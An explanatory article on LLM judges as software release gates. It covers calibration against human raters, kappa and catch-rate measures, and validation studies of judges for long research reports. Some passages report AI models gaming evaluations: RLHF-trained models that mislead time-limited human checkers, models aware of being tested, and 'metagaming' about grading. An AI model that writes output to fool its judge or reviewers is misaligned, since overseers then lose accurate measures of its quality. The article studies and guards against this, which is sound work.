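# LLM judges as release gates: calibration against human raters and the incentive to write reports that score well without being accurate

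## What a judge-based release gate is and what it decides

A release gate is a rule that blocks a new version of a software system from shipping unless its measured score passes a threshold. Developers have long used such gates for ordinary software, where an automatic test can compare the program's output with a known correct one. That comparison is unreliable for systems built on large language models (LLMs). *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) points out that two answers can name Paris as the capital of France in different words. The same model may also word its answer differently from one run to the next. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output, usually against written instructions. A judge-based release gate takes its score from such a judge.

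### The parts of a gate

Suppose an assistant answers users' questions by searching for sources and writing research reports, each several pages long with citations. Its developer will ship a new version only if fewer than 10% of the new version's reports are unacceptable. A report is unacceptable if a competent reader who checked it would refuse to rely on it. Nobody can check every report the new version will write, so the developer has to estimate the unacceptable share from a sample.

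The estimate begins with 200 test prompts, which are research questions resembling the ones users ask. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a test set, few enough to run after every change. The candidate version writes a report for each prompt. The judge receives each report with a judge prompt, which explains the task, and a rubric, which lists weighted criteria for the judge to mark as met or not met. For example, a criterion with a weight of 3 might require a citation for every figure, and one with a weight of 1 might require the opening paragraph to answer the question. The report's score is the total weight of the criteria marked as met. A report that earns less than, say, 70% of the available weight counts as unacceptable.

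The gate combines these 200 verdicts into one number for the version, the share of reports rejected. If the judge rejects 16 reports, the share is 8% and the version ships; if it rejects 24, the share is 12% and the version is held back. The gate has two thresholds, one for a single report and one for the whole version, and moving either can change what ships.

Other gates aggregate differently. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) sets a separate minimum for each criterion and lets a model through only if

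s_i ≥ θ_i for every criterion i from 1 to n,

where s_i is the model's score on criterion i for a given use and θ_i is the minimum an operator has chosen. The difference from an average is practical. A version that scores 0.6 on accuracy and 1.0 on style averages 0.8, which clears a threshold of 0.75, but it fails a rule that demands 0.75 on each. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues for the same separation by risk category, and adds that companies building on a provider's model should run gates of their own, since the provider can update the model underneath them.

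A gate can also have a third outcome between pass and fail. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that lets a build go forward if every quality dimension reaches its threshold and sends it back immediately if any dimension falls below a critical line, for example 70% of the target. Anything in between waits for engineers to review it. With a target of 0.90, the critical line would be 0.63, so a build scoring 0.85 would wait.

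### What the judge has in front of it

A judge can score one output alone (pointwise judging) or read two and pick the better one (pairwise judging). Bhavsar (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge vs Human Evaluation*, notes that pairwise results tend to vary less than absolute scores but give no absolute measure of performance. If 30% of the reports from the report-writing assistant's old version were unacceptable and 20% of the new version's are, the new version may win most of its comparisons and still miss the 10% standard. A gate with an absolute standard therefore needs some pointwise verdicts, even if the developer also compares versions side by side.

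Bhavsar also expected relative judgements to hold up better when a developer replaces the judge model, but the later *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that rankings change between judge versions too. It measured how similarly two rounds of judging ranked the same outputs, using a coefficient that reaches 1 for identical rankings. When the same version judged twice, the coefficient was mostly between 0.68 and 0.82. Between different versions, it was lower than for either version alone in all three model families tested. The judge's exact version is therefore as much a part of the gate's definition as the threshold.

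A judge's verdict also depends on the materials it receives. For a mathematics problem, a developer can supply a reference answer, which helps greatly because the judge no longer has to solve the problem. Research questions seldom have a single right report, so developers usually supply the source documents instead and instruct the judge to check each claim against them. Without the sources, a judge can assess only whether a claim sounds plausible and whether a citation is present. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) stresses that even with the sources, an ordinary judge scores a fixed set of materials and cannot search for a decisive document that was left out. Some newer judges are agents that run checks before giving a verdict.

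### The two gate errors

A gate can pass a version it should have stopped, which is a false accept, or block a version that was good enough. Suppose the judge rejects 16 of the 200 reports, but careful readers would have rejected 30. The true share in the sample is 15%, not 8%, and the gate passes an assistant that fails its developer's own standard. This first harms the people who rely on the bad reports, most of whom never agreed to the risk and cannot see it. Wrongly blocking a version loses the developer time and revenue and leaves users with the older, worse assistant. Users complain about bad reports, sometimes months later, whereas the team behind a blocked version feels the loss the same day. That difference probably pushes teams towards loosening a gate.

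The same judge can be too harsh on one measure and too lenient on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares scores from people and two OpenAI models on the same customer-service conversations. One measure was the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that the agent took only after the customer had confirmed. On the telecom calls the human score was 0.993, while the models gave 0.199 and 0.186. A gate requiring 0.9 on this measure would have blocked the agent despite its near-perfect human score. Another measure was whether the agent still reached the customer's goal after a speech-recognition error. Here the models were too generous, giving 0.270 and 0.317 against a human score of 0.051. The paper attributes much of the gap on the first measure to calls in which the agent was right to transfer the customer to a person.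 The judges sometimes credited the transfer as caution and sometimes marked it down as an unfinished task.

The error rate of a whole gate is harder to measure, because someone has to know which versions were actually worse. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes an industrial gate for systems that answer from retrieved documents, and includes a controlled study of its decisions. When the candidate had regressed, a naive gate promoted it in 29.3% to 41.8% of cases. The AGO gate estimates the probability of a regression instead of relying on a single score, and it treats missing data and judge failures as separate outcomes. It still promoted the worse version in 22.2% to 35.1% of cases.

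### A gate for anti-money-laundering work

Banks use language models to label suspicious transactions and to draft summaries for the investigators who review them. A fluent summary that the evidence does not support is a compliance problem. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) sets out a six-stage gate for this work that applies whenever engineers change the model, the prompt or the serving software.

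1. **Human adjudication.** Investigators review sampled cases and record the expected labels, narratives or rubric scores. These records become the reference set for everything that follows.
2. **Fixed checks.** Ordinary code tests whether the output is valid in format, fills in the required fields, uses only permitted labels and cites evidence.
3. **Reference metrics.** Where a reference answer exists, cheap formulas measure how closely the output's wording and meaning match it.
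4. **Judge panel.** Several LLM judges score the output against a rubric that investigators wrote. Each returns scores, a short rationale and a statement of confidence, or abstains. For loosely specified narratives the designers prefer a pairwise comparison with the version now in service.
5. **Decision.** The candidate goes forward or the system rolls back.
6. **Monitoring.** After deployment the new version runs in the background on live cases, or handles a small part of the traffic, while staff watch the results.

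Naik and colleagues require each candidate judge to pass a set of tests before it joins the panel. They compare its verdicts with the investigators' labels, both overall and on high-risk kinds of case. They also swap the order of answers, hide which model wrote each one, vary the length of paraphrases and corrupt the scanned evidence to see whether the verdicts change. If the judges on the panel disagree or report low confidence, the case goes to a person, whose ruling then enters the next reference set. The system also logs the versions of the judge, prompt, model and policy behind each decision so that an auditor can reconstruct it.

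The order of the stages saves money because code rejects malformed outputs before any judge reads them. Human decisions also come first, and they define what the judges should reproduce. The design has no published error rate. The paper's headline results concern speed, such as a rise from about 630 to 3,600 requests an hour, which the paper presents as evidence about serving. They do not show how often the gate would stop a bad version.

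### Why judges took over from people

Human grading is slow and expensive. The raters in the voice-agent study by Singh and colleagues got through 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour day, or about 24 to 36 minutes each. At that pace, grading 200 research reports once would take 80 to 120 hours, and the developer would have to repeat the grading for every candidate version. Commey puts the cost of human evaluation at $1,000 or more per thousand items and the wait at several days, compared with $10 to $50 and a few hours for an LLM judge. These are rough ranges from earlier literature, but the cost gap is twentyfold or more, so the judge would still be much cheaper even if the estimates were somewhat off.

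LLM judges gained credibility in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn test questions for chat assistants. According to Maxim AI, a vendor of evaluation tools, the study found that LLM judges agreed with crowdsourced human preferences in more than 80% of pairwise comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. Those comparisons were about which of two chat answers people liked better, so the result doesn't show that a judge can tell whether a ten-page report deserves trust. A human rater who has not opened the report's sources can get that wrong in the same way a judge does.

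### How common judge gates are

Most adoption figures come from companies that sell evaluation tools, and the figures conflict. Singh and colleagues cite a survey finding that 92% of teams run LLM judges in their continuous integration and deployment pipelines, the automated systems that test and release software. Their source is a post by Bhavsar on the blog of Galileo, one such vendor, but the post's October 2024 text contains neither a survey nor that number. A later revision may have taken the number from Galileo's own survey of more than 500 enterprise practitioners, published as *The State of Eval Engineering Report* (2026). Yet in *The State of AI Evaluations in 2026*, Galileo's summary of that survey, Wells reports that 67% of teams use LLM judges and that 93% have major reliability problems with them. Teams that run judges in a release pipeline are a subset of teams that use judges,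 so the 92% and 67% figures cannot both be true of the same group. The 92% figure is best not used until the survey question behind it is available.

Other counts are lower. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey with 1,340 responses from late 2025, found that 53.3% of organisations that evaluate their agents use LLM judges and 59.8% use human review. LangChain also sells evaluation software. The academic study *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) wanted automated evaluation but still relied on their own intuition, user feedback and experts. Judges are common, usually with people working alongside them. These surveys don't show how many developers let a judge's score block a release by itself.

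At companies that run many live experiments, a judge's approval may only advance a version to its next test. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes evaluations as a filter that discards weak candidates before trials with real users.

The leading laboratories publish a system card with each major model, which describes the tests it went through. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, reports automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 on traits such as awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts scoring 6 or higher, which for awareness of being tested was 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Like the report gate, these audits use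 a cut-off for each case and a percentage for the model, but people weigh the percentage along with much else. In the September 2026 card for the preceding versions, Anthropic attributed part of its assessment to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra includes a pairwise comparison of the model with its predecessor on difficult requests taken from real use and from human testers who tried to provoke failures. A later correction to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The card also has a section on what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded.

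### The score as a proxy

The judge's score is a proxy. The developer wants to know how many reports a careful reader would reject, but measures how many the judge rejects. These numbers can differ even when nobody is trying to game the judge. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* describes a typical case, in which a generic helpfulness score looks good, the product ships, and users run into a failure that the score didn't cover.

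A gate turns a score of 12% from information about the assistant into an obstacle to releasing months of work, which gives everyone who worked on the version a reason to bring the score down. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people or systems optimise it. Naik and colleagues warn of this danger, noting that optimisation can reward highly formatted outputs that are not faithful enough to the evidence. The developers of the report-writing assistant can get from 12% to 8% by correcting reports that were wrong. They can pass the gate just as easily by changing how the wrong reports read until the judge stops rejecting them.

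## How agreement between a judge and human raters is measured

A developer can learn how often a judge is wrong only by having people grade some of the outputs the judge has graded. These outputs form the calibration set. Every later estimate of the judge's errors depends on this set, so a mistake in building it also affects the release gate.

### Building a calibration set

For the report-writing assistant, the developer starts with a random sample of real users' questions and the reports the assistant wrote in reply. Invented questions are a poor substitute, though the developer of a new product may have nothing else. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) validated a judge for ChatInvent, a chemistry assistant at AstraZeneca that did not yet have a representative record of user queries. They wrote 20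 questions by hand and had a language model rephrase each one four times. They acknowledge that this varied the wording but not the tasks.

If 10% of reports are unacceptable, a random sample of 100 contains about ten of them, too few to measure how well the judge finds bad reports. The developer therefore adds bad reports from user complaints or older versions, and labels them as additions because the enlarged set no longer shows how common bad reports are. Granqvist and colleagues oversampled complex multi-step questions when they chose 30 outputs for experts to grade. Even so, by majority vote, the experts rated none of the outputs negatively on two of the four criteria, relevance and clarity of structure, so the set can't show whether the judge would catch an irrelevant output.

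At least three people should grade each report. They should work alone, using the same rubric as the judge, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which version wrote the report. Scores from a rater with inside knowledge should be recorded separately. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long written answers to German law problems, collected three blind reviews of each answer and a fourth from the person who had written the problem, but excluded the fourth when measuring agreement between reviewers. Including some outputs twice also helps, because it shows how consistently each rater scores. Granqvist and colleagues showed their five experts five of the outputs twice, and on average the experts repeated their own score 82% of the time.

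When raters disagree, most studies use the majority vote as the label. Granqvist and colleagues resolved ties in favour of the lower score. For research reports, a majority vote can be wrong in a predictable way, because two raters who skimmed will outvote the one who opened the source and found that it did not support the claim. An adjudicator who rereads the disputed passage alongside the evidence can correct this. The developer should also keep the original ratings, since their spread shows which reports are hard to grade.

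Finally, the developer splits the set, tunes the judge prompt on one part and leaves the other untouched until the final measurement. Otherwise the prompt may fit the quirks of the reports used to tune it. Granqvist and colleagues drew worked examples for their judge from 20 of the graded outputs and tested it on the other ten. Its average alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The ten outputs were scored on four criteria, which gives only 40 scores, so the gain equals a net five corrections of half a point each.

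### Percent agreement, kappa and the catch rate

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the humans reach the same verdict. Suppose that people grade 100 reports and fail 10 of them. The judge also fails 10, but only two are the same reports. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible combinations:

| | Judge rejects | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
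| **Humans reject** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Humans accept** | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judge and the human raters agree on 2 + 82 = 84 reports, or 84%. A judge that passed every report without reading it would do better, agreeing with the raters on 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

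Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each side rejected reports at random at its own rate. Both sides reject 10% of the reports, so p_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 and κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the judge that reads nothing would get, means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa exposes the bad judge, but it also depends on the share of bad reports in the calibration set. Suppose a much better judge catches 80% of bad reports and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. On a set that is half bad, its agreement is 85% and its kappa is 0.70. On a set with 10% bad reports, the same judge's agreement rises to 89% while its kappa falls to 0.53. A developer who compares kappas from sets with different shares of bad reports may therefore pick the worse judge. Kappa also treats a missed bad report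 and a false alarm as equally serious.

The catch rate avoids both problems. In the example, the judge found 2 of the 10 reports that humans rejected, a catch rate of 20%. Its false alarm rate was 8 out of 90, or about 9%. The judge and the humans both rejected 10% of the reports, but the share the judge rejects would barely change if the reports got much worse. If the next version wrote 30 bad reports in every 100, the judge would reject 6 of those and about 6 of the 70 good ones, for a measured share of 12%. For a version with no bad reports, the measured share would be about 9%. The difference is only three points, and with 200 test reports chance alone can move the measured share that far. A developer who knows the catch rate and the false alarm rate can also correct the measured share, which neither agreement nor kappa allows.

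Some judges give scores instead of verdicts, and for these developers often report a rank correlation. Spearman's version converts each side's scores to ranks and, if there are no ties, computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between the two ranks of an item and n is the number of items. It equals 1 when both sides put the items in the same order. A judge that gives every report 20 points more than people do therefore has a rank correlation of 1, yet it passes reports that belong below the line.

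Similar averages can also hide errors on individual answers. The main judge in *BenGER*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, had an average score within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average on a 100-point scale. Its scores for individual answers differed from the reviewers' mean by an average of 10.8 points, but the errors in the two directions cancelled out. Nagl and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60 on the pass-or-fail decision.

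### What 60 graded answers can show

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, the study behind the three-outcome gate described earlier, included a human check of this kind. The check used 60 answers from a marketing assistant, of which the gate's automatic checks had failed 20 and passed 40. Two people and an LLM judge (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the gate's verdict.

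| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First human and second human | 83.3% | 0.359 |
| LLM judge and first human | 80.0% | 0.444 |
| LLM judge and second human | 73.3% | 0.149 |
| Gate and first human | 66.7% | 0.167 |
| Gate and second human | 63.3% | 0.000 |
| LLM judge and gate | 63.3% | 0.132 |

These figures imply that the first human rejected 12 answers and the second rejected 6, with 4 in common. The judge rejected 16, including 8 of the first human's 12 and 3 of the second's 6. Its catch rate is therefore 67% if the developer uses the first human's ratings as the standard and 50% if it uses the second's.

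The kappa is 0.000 because the second human rejected 10% of the answers whether the gate had failed them (2 of 20) or passed them (4 of 40), so the gate's verdict did not predict that person's. But the gate had failed 16 of those 20 answers for arriving too slowly, which a reader cannot see in the text. The kappa is therefore no evidence against LLM judges. The judge rejected 9 of the 40 answers the gate had passed, for faults such as truncated text and invented product features.

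With sixty items, the estimates have wide margins of error. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals for kappa of about 0.16 to 0.73 between the judge and the first human, about −0.21 to 0.51 between the judge and the second, and 0 to 0.72 between the two humans. These intervals overlap too much to show whether the judge agrees with people better or worse than they agree with each other. The true catch rate, measured at 8 in 12, could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 86%. Because a third of the sample came from gate failures, none of the percentages describes ordinary traffic.

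A small study can still reveal a gross failure. If the judge had caught none of the 12, a true catch rate much above 25% would have been implausible. A small study can also show what kinds of cases cause the disagreement, as it did here with the slow answers. A precise estimate requires more bad cases, about 60 to measure a catch rate near 80% to within ten points either way. If 10% of reports are bad, people would have to grade about 600 randomly sampled reports to find that many.

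### When a judge may replace a human rater

Kappa has no built-in threshold for deciding whether a value such as 0.44 is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a six-step test that compares the judge with individual people instead of with a fixed number. The judge may stand in for a human rater if it represents the rest of the group about as well as that rater does.

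1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels it too.
2. The developer sets one rater aside. On each item, the judge scores the share of the remaining raters whose label it matches, and the rater set aside gets a score in the same way. Suppose two raters reject a report and a third accepts it. With the third set aside, a judge that rejects the report scores 1 and the third rater scores 0.
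3. The developer computes two shares over all the items: ρ_f, the share on which the judge scored at least as high as the rater, and ρ_h, the share on which the rater scored at least as high as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 for every rater and tightens the significance threshold to allow for running several tests at once.
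6. The winning rate ω is the share of raters against whom the judge succeeded. If ω is at least 0.5, the judge may replace a human.

Whether a judge passes depends heavily on ε, the leeway it is given. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, so the judge gets more leeway when human raters cost more. In their experiments, almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. They also warn that a developer could get a pass by recruiting weak raters, and ask that the raters' agreement with one another be reported beside the result.

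A more serious problem for a release gate is that a judge can pass the test without catching any bad reports. Suppose three experts agree perfectly on 100 reports and reject 10, while the judge passes all 100, giving it a catch rate of zero. The judge ties with each expert on 90 reports and loses on 10, so ρ_f is 0.90 and ρ_h is 1. The shortfall of 0.10 is within the expert allowance of 0.2, and with 100 items the t-test is significant (t ≈ −3.3), so the judge counts as beating all three experts.

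Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in practice. In one set of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 did best by their measure, and it was the only model that also gave top scores nearly every time. Yet across the whole dataset, its scores barely correlated with the human ones (0.12). They suggest giving rare labels more weight when the labels are this lopsided. A developer whose bad reports are rare should do that, and should check the catch rate in any case.

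The original test also requires the same people to grade every item, which is hard to arrange when each item is a ten-page report. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws a panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's, and measures chance-corrected agreement across the panels before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, agreement falls by less than a tenth of the existing human disagreement. For example, if the human panels agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must stay above 0.56. The judge that passes everything would fail this test, because the test allows no fall in agreement when the experts agree perfectly.

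Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. The task affected the results most. Every judge passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews, but none did on a set about loneliness, even though its human raters agreed at 0.90. A judge's success on someone else's task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will assess research reports.

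Even within one task, a judge's agreement with human raters can depend on who wrote the text. When Nagl and colleagues applied the original test to their law answers, GPT-5.4-mini had a winning rate of 0.60 on answers written by people, alone or with AI help, and 0.00 on answers written by language models. All six judges they tried did worse on the model-written answers, which are the only kind a release gate grades. These rates are imprecise, since each reviewer had scored between 7 and 21 answers and the 95% interval around the 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. They are still reason enough to build the calibration set from the assistant's own reports.

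### Reports with more than one defensible rating

Kappa and the replacement tests treat disagreement as noise around a right answer, but sometimes there is no right answer. For example, a report may answer a medical question correctly in language that only a specialist can follow, and two careful readers may differ on whether they would rely on it. Expert grades for long texts vary widely even under an established scheme. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

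Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace part of the trouble to the way developers collect ratings. A rater normally has to pick one option (forced choice). Guerdan and colleagues compare this with letting the rater mark every option that seems reasonable, which they call a response set. Consider two reports, each graded by 100 people:

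- On report A, 60 people find only "acceptable" defensible and 40 find only "unacceptable" defensible.
- On report B, 20 people find only "acceptable" defensible, and 80 think either verdict could be right. Forced to choose, those 80 split evenly.

Reports A and B each get 60 votes for "acceptable" and 40 against, but 40% of readers would endorse rejecting A and 80% would endorse rejecting B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this difference cannot be recovered from forced choices alone, even if the raters make no mistakes. The loss matters most when people and judges break ties differently. If people who are torn tend to accept and the judge tends to reject, the judge's way of breaking ties registers as error in an ordinary agreement score.

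To see whether this could change which judge a developer picks, they tested five commercial models on a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The dataset recorded only forced choices, so they had to assume what share of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 20% or less, choosing by ordinary agreement led to the best judge for filtering comments. At 30%, it led to a judge that made the same filtering decision as people on 55% of comments, while another judge did so on 84%. Ordinary agreement can therefore lead a developer to a much worse judge, but how often it does depends on a share that nobody had measured.

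A developer can easily fix this by adding a third option, such as "either verdict is defensible", and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts apply. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced-choice ratings. If a developer has to keep the forced-choice format, the most helpful change tested was collecting three ratings per item instead of one.

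Raters can also disagree because they interpret the rubric differently. Granqvist and colleagues give this explanation for the ChatInvent study, where five experts judged whether the assistant had stayed within its intended scope. One expert marked 1 of the 30 outputs as falling short, and another marked 13. A developer who sees a pattern like that should rewrite the criterion and have people grade again.

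### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, although developers often treat the agreement between two people as the most a judge could achieve. Suppose every report has a right verdict and each rater finds it 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two raters then agree on 82% of reports: 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. A perfect judge would agree with either of them 90% of the time.

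The judge looks even better when it is compared with a majority vote. If three such raters are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time would agree with that majority on 88% of reports, while any two raters would agree with each other on 82%. The judge would seem to outperform the humans only because voting had removed much of their noise. Granqvist and colleagues found that their judges agreed with the majority more than the experts agreed with one another, but cautioned against reading much into this for the same reason. The alternative annotator test makes the comparison fair by measuring each person against the others in the same way as the judge.

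A judge can still be better than a typical rater. In 49 of the 71 passes that Omar and colleagues recorded, replacing a person with the judge raised the panel's agreement. One of their datasets, a collection of small photographs, had independent labels of what each picture showed. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person on this dataset passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

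Disagreement among human raters limits how much a developer can learn about a judge. If the raters barely agree, a good judge is hard to tell from a poor one. Omar and colleagues found that a judge answering at random starts to pass their test once human agreement drops below 0.1, and they advise against running the test when agreement is below 0.2.

### When raters make the same mistakes as the judge

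The calculation above assumed that the judge and the human raters make mistakes independently. But human raters have limited time and like clear writing, so they may well be misled by the same reports as the judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested people who had three to ten minutes to check each answer. They compared a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval. The training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading-comprehension questions and by 18.3% on programming problems.

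Raters may also notice a fault without lowering the score. The ChatInvent judge withheld full marks for completeness in four cases because a table lacked a required column. In two of them, the expert had noted the same omission and still chose "Complete". Granqvist and colleagues interpret this as a difference in standards, in which the judge scored against the wording of the task and the experts considered whether the answer was useful. That interpretation is fair for a missing column, but it would be less reassuring if the missing item were a failed experiment or a source that contradicted the conclusion.

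Mistakes that the raters and the judge share are dangerous because they improve every figure in this section. For example, 20 of 100 reports might be unacceptable, 10 of them clumsy and 10 polished. If the raters and the judge both reject only the 10 clumsy ones, agreement is 100%, kappa is 1 and the measured catch rate is 100%, but the real catch rate is 50%. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the judge limits every test that relies on human labels.

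A developer can get around this only with evidence that does not come from the raters' impressions. For example, the developer can plant errors in otherwise good reports, such as a figure changed so that it no longer matches its source, and count how many the raters find. If they find 12 of 20, the raters miss many errors of that kind, and a judge that matches their labels perfectly would miss them too. Giving raters the source documents and enough time to check individual claims should raise that number, but they would grade far fewer reports per day.

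## What validation studies found for judges of long reports

Long reports are the hardest case for checking a judge because people take so long to grade them. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep FinResearch Bench* that each annotator needed tens of hours to grade one investment report. At 20 hours per report, two people each grading all 200 of the report-writing assistant's test reports would spend a total of 8,000 hours, or about four working years. Researchers therefore test their judges on small samples, and some also save effort in ways that make the judge look better than it is.

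### What expert guidance adds

For *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected two independent ratings of each of 45 reports from experts in the report's subject. Five language models graded the same reports under four conditions, each giving the judge more to work with than the last. The table gives averages over the five models. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how far several raters agree beyond chance. Both equal 1 when the match is perfect.

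| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Agreement with experts on pairs of reports | Alpha among the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall grade | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus broad quality dimensions | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| The same, plus 101 detailed rubric items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| The same, plus expert guidance for each task | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
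| *Two human experts compared* | 0.81 | 79% | |

Once the judge had the broad dimensions, adding the 101 rubric items made almost no difference. Alpha rose by 0.01, and the other two measures fell slightly. Rubric items list what a judge should look at, but a judge without subject knowledge still can't determine whether the analysis is right. The guidance supplies that knowledge. For each task, an expert listed what an adequate report should contain, as statements a judge can check against the text, and a second expert reviewed the list.

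A developer with 200 fixed test prompts could have such guidance written once and reuse it for every version. Nobody can write it in advance for questions users have not asked yet, so the 0.64 is a better estimate of how a judge would do on live traffic.

### The choice of judge model

The choice of model can matter more than its instructions. Haque and colleagues had eight finance experts grade 32 reports, written by four commercial research agents that each covered the same eight companies. At least two experts graded each report as poor, fair, good or excellent on comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions and analytical depth. Three language models then graded the reports using the same guidance. GPT-5 agreed with the experts in 80% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 31%. On the reports from OpenAI's agent, the rates were 75%, 45% and 30%.

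Every rate for a single agent is a multiple of five points, which suggests only 20 comparisons per agent. An observed 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 53% to 89%. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is too wide for chance to explain, but the individual percentages are rough. On the reports from Perplexity's agent, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts in none of the comparisons, and the results include no correlation for it. Claude Sonnet 4 probably gave all of those reports the same grade, which would make the correlation undefined.

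Haque and colleagues then used GPT-5 to compare the agents with professional analysts, whose reports averaged 2.84 on the four-point scale against 2.31 for the best agent. The check against experts had covered only AI-written reports. The German law study described earlier found that judges agreed with people less on model-written answers than on human-written ones, so a judge that is accurate on one kind of writing may not be as accurate on the other.

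### Narrow questions and overall preferences

Judges and people agree far more often when the question is narrow. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the grading of a report into hundreds of small items based on Wikipedia. One item is whether a history of roguelike video games identifies the 1980 game Rogue as the forerunner of the genre. Two annotators labelled each of 3,695 items without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.84. The best of three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.89 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives covered and uncovered items equal weight. With a third label for partly covered items, its score fell to 0.81.

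Those 3,695 items come from 12 reports. That is enough items to measure the judge's accuracy on a typical item, but too few reports to show reliably how much that accuracy varies between reports.

Accurate verdicts on items also don't guarantee a sensible score for the report. In a separate exercise, three experts per question rated 72 reports from 1 to 10 without knowing which agent had written them. Huang and colleagues then used the judge's item verdicts to score the same reports in several ways. The plain share of items covered had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings. A formula that rewards a report for covering many directions and for following each one through several connected facts reached 0.83. Both scores used the same verdicts, so the difference came entirely from how they were combined, and a gate that adds up rubric points has the same problem.

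At the other extreme, raters only say which of two reports is better. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 judge on reports from an automated pipeline that develops a research idea, runs experiments and writes up the results. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI each compared one pair of reports, with five people on each of ten pairs. The judge agreed with individual raters 68% of the time and two raters agreed with each other 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

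The 95% interval around the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may be no better than a typical expert. Even a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched only 72% to 78% of the votes, because agreement among the five raters was 58% and they were unanimous on at most three of the ten pairs. The result is good evidence that the judge's preferences are no more unusual than an expert's, but poor evidence that either can recognise the better report.

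### How anchoring and reuse inflate agreement

A cheaper way to validate a judge is to show annotators its score and ask whether the score is reasonable. Suppose experts working independently would give a report 3 out of 5 and the judge gives it 4. Many annotators would accept the 4 because it is close to their own view and they would need a reason to reject it. They also start from the score they were shown when they assess the report, an effect called anchoring. A judge that scores every report one point too high could therefore have nearly all its scores accepted. Such a study measures whether annotators find a score acceptable, but validating a release gate requires knowing whether they would have given that score independently.

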